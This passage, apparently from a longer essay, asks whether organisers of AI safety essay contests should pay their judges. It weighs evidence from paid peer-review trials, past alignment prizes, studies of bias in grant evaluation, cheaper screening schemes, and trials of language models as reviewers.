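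The people offered money wrote 206 reviews. At the same rate as those offered nothing, they would have written about 175, so the journal spent $51,500 to gain about 31 extra reviews, or more than $1,600 each. It could have gained as many by sending about 74 more unpaid invitations. A medical journal can usually find that many more people to ask, but the organiser of a contest on alignment plans may not be able to.

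Biology Open got much larger effects by changing several things at once. In the second half of 2024, it recruited 80 reviewers in advance for a trial with 20 manuscripts. According to EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025), some reviewers received £600 a quarter for reviewing up to three manuscripts, and others received £220 per manuscript. Gorelick and Clark (2025), in *Fast & Fair peer review*, found that paying per manuscript was better value. A reviewer on the quarterly rate who received only one manuscript would have cost £600 for that review.

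*Biology Open* made the £220 scheme its normal procedure in 2025. Reviewers get the money only if they are both prompt and useful. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* compares the results with those for manuscripts still sent to unpaid reviewers.

| | Journal of Public Economics | Critical Care Medicine | Biology Open, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
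| Payment | $100 for meeting a four-week deadline | $250 per review | £220 per review, if prompt and good enough |
| How the groups were formed | At random | Alternating two-week periods | By availability of a contracted reviewer |
| Invitations accepted, paid v unpaid | Little or no difference | 53% v 48% | 67% v 23% |
| Reviews finished, of those accepted | Not compared here | 94% v 88% | 98% v 87% |
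| Speed | Median 8 days faster | Median 11 v 12 days | Average 5.5 v 37.7 working days to a first decision |
| Quality | Little or no difference | Median 75 out of 100 for both | Fewer low-scoring reviews when paid |

Pay can't explain all of the faster reviewing at Biology Open. Its paid reviewers had already signed contracts and knew the deadline, whereas unpaid reviewers were invited without warning. The two sets of papers also differed. Gorelick explained in *Biology Open 2025* (2026) that a paper went to unpaid reviewers if nobody under contract had the right expertise, or if it had come from a sister journal. Papers on unusual subjects are probably slow to review whether or not the reviewers are paid.

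*Will Paying Reviewers Ease the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) raises another doubt. A researcher may do a paid review first and put unpaid ones aside, but no journal would have that advantage if they all paid. Chetty, Saez and Sándor checked whether reviews at other journals slowed down and found little or no effect, though only one journal was paying at the time. The doubt matters to a funder who hopes to increase the total amount of judging in AI safety. It should matter much less to the organizer of a single contest, who would benefit from being the only one paying.

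### What carries over to a contest

Payment seems to work best at getting people to finish what they agreed to do, which matters even more for contests than for journals. A journal can wait for a late report or ask someone else. If a contest judge stops halfway through a batch, some entries get fewer readings than others, and in the December AI-Plans contest those differences were enough to change the ranking.

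Pay may also matter more to a contest judge than to a journal reviewer. A reviewer may hope to publish in the journal, and reviewing is an accepted part of an academic job. Neither reason applies to judging a $1,000 contest for a website, so organisers who don't pay have to rely on enthusiasm or friendship.

The quality results are harder to apply to contests. In the medical and biology trials, editors rated how good or useful each review was. Those ratings can't show whether the reviewer was right about the paper, which is mostly what a contest entrant cares about. The editors at Critical Care Medicine also rated only 205 of the 333 reports, according to *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025). A contest judge also has to compare dozens of entries, perhaps while tired, whereas a reviewer advises on one paper at a time.

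### Who can afford to judge for nothing

Gavin Leech read 170 entries, which would have taken 85 hours at half an hour each. People with savings or an employer who allows it can give up two working weeks, but people who are paid by the hour or have small children usually can't. An unpaid panel therefore tends to consist of people who already have comfortable positions in the field, which is awkward when the contest is meant to attract criticism of the field.

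Paying judges might help most in recruiting outsiders. A political scientist who thinks AI safety is misguided has little reason to volunteer 20 hours of judging for a contest run by people she disagrees with, but she might do it for $1,000. The EA panelist who liked Michael Nielsen's idea of a second, hostile panel would probably have needed a budget for it.

A fee of $25 an essay is less likely to attract a senior researcher at an AI company, who can afford to judge for nothing but can't spare the time. The well-known judges in the December AI-Plans contest apparently worked without a fee. Giving such people fewer entries to read may attract them more than money would.

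An organiser who pays judges can withhold the money if they do poor work. Gorelick doesn't pay for a late or careless review, whereas a contest organiser can only send reminders to a volunteer. But this power is riskier when the organiser is also the target of the criticism. If a foundation can refuse to pay for "poor" judging, a judge may hesitate to give first prize to an essay that calls the foundation's grants a waste. The foundation could avoid this by making payment depend only on things anyone can check, such as whether the judge scored every assigned entry by the deadline and gave a reason for each score.

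A paid judge who hopes for more work might still be tempted to please the organiser, but volunteers aren't necessarily more independent. Several of the unpaid EA judges worked for organisations that entrants were criticising, and Open Philanthropy's judges were its own staff. A visiting economist with a fixed fee and no expectation of further work depends on the organiser much less than those judges did. ERROR gives its reviewers similar protection by paying them a base fee whatever they find, though they look for flaws and don't choose winners.

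People also worry that money will spoil a volunteer's motives. In Gneezy and Rustichini's experiment, students paid a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than students paid nothing, and offering a philosopher $10 for an afternoon of judging might backfire in the same way. The journal experiment is more reassuring because it involved the same kind of work as judging. After the $100 payments stopped, reviewers who had received them were no slower than those who had only ever had the four-week deadline. An organiser can also let judges decline the fee or give it to charity.

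The most obvious objection to paying judges is that it leaves less money for entrants. In the EA contest, paying them $20,000 would have meant giving up all the honourable mentions or raising that much more. Entrants might still have been better off. In the earlier raffle example, erratic judging discouraged the 20 entrants as much as halving the $500 prize would have. An organiser who could fix the judging for less than $250 would do better to spend the money on that than on prizes.

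Whether judges should be paid depends on whether fees would fix the judging. In OpenAI's Kaggle contest, entrants competed for $500,000 while jurors reportedly volunteered. OpenAI could easily have paid them too.

### Whether money buys better judgement

Paying judges for good work might improve their verdicts if they were careless or dishonest. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied a competition where carelessness and dishonesty do not seem to have been the problem.

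Researchers helped an American medical school run the first stage of a grant competition on hormone-related disease, with $2,500 for each of the 12 best ideas. The competition received 150 proposals. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's scientists as evaluators and randomly gave each about 15 proposals, with the names removed. Evaluators scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact and couldn't see one another's scores.

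The evaluators disagreed a great deal. Differences between the proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores, and differences in evaluators' generosity explained another 19%. Part of the remaining variation was related to expertise. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, with a gap of about one point between the closest and the most distant.

They also marked down the most novel fifth of proposals, though a little novelty raised a proposal's score. A librarian had assigned standard subject terms to each proposal, and Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by counting the pairs of terms that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The researchers controlled for the author's record and the proposal's subject, but they couldn't rule out that very novel ideas are worse on average.

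Self-interest didn't explain the results well. An evaluator protecting her own field should have reacted most sharply to the proposals closest to it, especially the original ones. Instead, scores rose steadily with a proposal's distance from the evaluator's field, and the effect didn't depend on how novel the proposal was or how senior the evaluator was. A fee wouldn't change either of the causes Boudreau and colleagues suggest: specialists notice more of a proposal's problems, and everyone tends to misread ideas that don't fit what they already know.

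Some remedies are free. If two specialists read one entry and two outsiders read another, the first starts about a point behind, because specialists give lower scores. An organiser can prevent this by giving every entry the same mix of readers. Boudreau and colleagues found signs that the specialists' ranking was the more meaningful one, particularly among the best proposals, so using only outsiders because they score more generously would be a mistake. The choice of judges mattered a lot, since ranking each proposal by the score of the evaluator whose expertise was closest to it would have moved the average proposal by about 32 places out of 150.

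Judges' tendency to mark down novel work is harder to remove, because adding more judges with the same tendency won't cancel it out. The EA panel was willing to let an entry succeed on the strong support of a few judges, which is a sensible precaution and also costs nothing.

Money can buy more readings, which reduces the part of the disagreement that is just noise. After the researchers allowed for how good each proposal was and how harsh each evaluator was, scores still varied by a typical 1.7 points. The average of *k* independent readings has a typical error of

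1.7 / √*k*

Two readings of an entry leave an error of about 1.2 points, and eight reduce it to 0.6. At $25 a reading, halving the error raises the cost per entry from $50 to $200. Few organisers could afford eight readings of every entry, but they could afford them for the handful closest to the line between winning and losing.

### Two prizes judged by their organisers

Organisers can avoid recruiting judges by judging the entries themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, who later criticised the EA contest, ran the AI Alignment Prize with Vladimir Slepnev from 2017 to 2019. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, funded it. The prize was for new work on alignment, not specifically for criticism, but judging it still meant comparing essays on unsolved problems.

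In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano wrote that they were delighted with the first round and had given out $15,000 instead of the planned $5,000. Mowshowitz and Slepnev exceeded their budget again in the second round, paying $15,000 instead of $10,000. The number of entrants then dropped sharply, to only 12 in the third round.

| Round ended | Entries | Winners | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
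| December 2017 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

In their last *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev said that participation had been slowing and that the prize wasn't worth continuing in its current form. LessWrong's page about the prize lists the organisers' time and a lack of prestige as its two bottlenecks. A commenter on the announcement who still thought the prize a good use of money said that the main resource it required was time. A reader asked whether this meant the judges' time, the organisers' or the entrants', and apparently got no answer.

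The amount of reading probably didn't end the prize, since the number of entries had fallen by three-quarters and there was less to read than ever. If two people had each spent four hours on each of the last ten entries, their 80 hours would have been worth $4,000 at $50 an hour, compared with $20,000 in prizes. The organiser who suggested stopping said the main reason was that it isn't fun to work on a project that isn't growing. Judging may also have seemed less worthwhile with ten entries than with 40.

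If the organisers were volunteers, a salary might have kept them going, but it wouldn't have brought the entrants back. Some readers said they had lost interest because the winners were mostly established researchers who would have done the work anyway. The organisers could have offered ten times as much prize money, but one of them expected that to attract mostly bad entries, creating more judging work for little benefit. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the prize but doesn't appear to have published them, so there is no record of how many hours the judging took.

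One commenter in the same discussion called senior researchers the scarcest resource in the field and doubted that money would persuade them to do more mentoring, because mentoring competes with their research. Judging also competes with their research, so pay may not persuade them to judge either.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that Christiano founded, made the two overlap. In early 2022 it ran a prize for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* records 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in awards. According to LessWrong, the contest drew 197 entries in all, and its 32 winners shared $274,000.

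ARC hasn't published its judging hours either. If two researchers had each spent two hours on every entry, judging would have taken 788 hours, worth $39,400 at $50 an hour, or about 14% of the prize money. Besides ranking the entries, ARC planned to publish summaries of the proposals together with counterexamples, which are situations in which a proposal would fail. Looking for a counterexample is both a way to judge a proposal and a step towards solving the problem. Judges and everyone else learn much less when an essay is only given a score, such as 6 out of 10.

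ARC would have given Holden Karnofsky $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board. That rule protects against favouring a friend of the organisation. It doesn't help an entrant whose idea ARC's researchers failed to understand, since nobody outside ARC had a vote.

### Cheaper ways to get entries read

Using salaried staff as judges is the simplest alternative to paying outsiders, and it suits a funder that wants to know what would change its own mind. Judging takes staff away from other work, but nobody has to negotiate a fee. A contest run by volunteers doesn't have this option.

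An honorarium, a fixed sum that isn't meant to cover the full value of someone's time, is easier to budget for than an hourly rate. Biology Open's quarterly payments were poor value partly because nobody could know how many manuscripts would arrive. A contest organiser can wait until the deadline has passed and she knows the number of entries, then offer each judge, say, $200 for a batch of eight, or $25 an entry. A judge who reads slowly isn't paid for the extra time.

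Screening in two stages saves much more. If judges read each of 100 entries four times, at half an hour a reading, the cost is $10,000. Suppose instead that two people spend ten minutes each on every entry and choose 25, which three judges then read properly. The total is

(100 × 2 × 1/6 × $50) + (25 × 3 × 1/2 × $50) ≈ $3,540

Screeners who read quickly may favour familiar points that are neatly made. If evaluators misread novel ideas even when they have time, they'll probably do worse in ten minutes. The organiser can reduce this risk by letting either screener put an entry through alone.

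Entrants can also judge one another, going further than the partner reviews in the first AI-Plans contest. If 40 entrants each had to read three other entries, the contest would gain 120 readings, worth $3,000 on the same assumptions. But the entrants would bear that cost. Each would spend an hour and a half reading, which is worth $75, far more than the $1.25 that the average entrant gained in the raffle example, so some people would stop entering.

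Entrants who judge each other also have a reason to give their rivals low marks. The organiser could split them into two groups with separate prizes and have each group judge the other, so that a harsh mark doesn't help the person who gives it. She could also include a few entries that an expert has already scored and ignore anyone whose marks are very different from the expert's. That would catch lazy judges, but it would also exclude an entrant who had noticed something the expert had missed.

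The cheapest judge is a language model. The Unjournal asked GPT-5.2 Pro to rate 55 papers, each of which at least two paid experts had already evaluated. The correlation between the model's ratings and the experts' was between about 0.4 and 0.6, depending on what they were rating. At 0.5, the model's rating accounts for a quarter of the variation in the experts'. Human experts often disagree too, so without the correlation between one expert and another, it's hard to say how much worse the model was than a human expert.

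GPT-5 Pro's written criticisms are more revealing. For a meta-analysis on child development, it covered only 40% of the experts' points. The experts questioned whether a questionnaire was valid in India, while GPT-5 Pro concentrated on statistical method. In another case, the experts placed a paper on forest regrowth at the 50th percentile and GPT-5 Pro placed it at the 87th. It had supposedly found 88% of the experts' objections, but it seems to have missed one of the most important, that the paper's forecasting model used information from the period it was supposed to predict.

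Even the figures for coverage are doubtful, because The Unjournal had GPT-5 Pro decide which of the model's criticisms matched the experts'. In one paper, the experts found a unit conversion error. The model complained about the wording of a related question, a problem the paper's authors had already acknowledged, and GPT-5 Pro counted this as a 90% match. The team describes all these results as preliminary and plans to have people check them. Newer models may do better.

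The Unjournal thinks reliable models could reduce its cost per paper from $1,700 to about $400, most of which would still pay people. For now, a contest organiser could use a model for jobs where mistakes are easy to correct, such as grouping entries that make the same point or checking whether a quotation is accurate. She could also let it add entries to the shortlist but never remove any, because a judge would lose half an hour on a bad essay it recommended, but nobody would find out if it rejected a good one.
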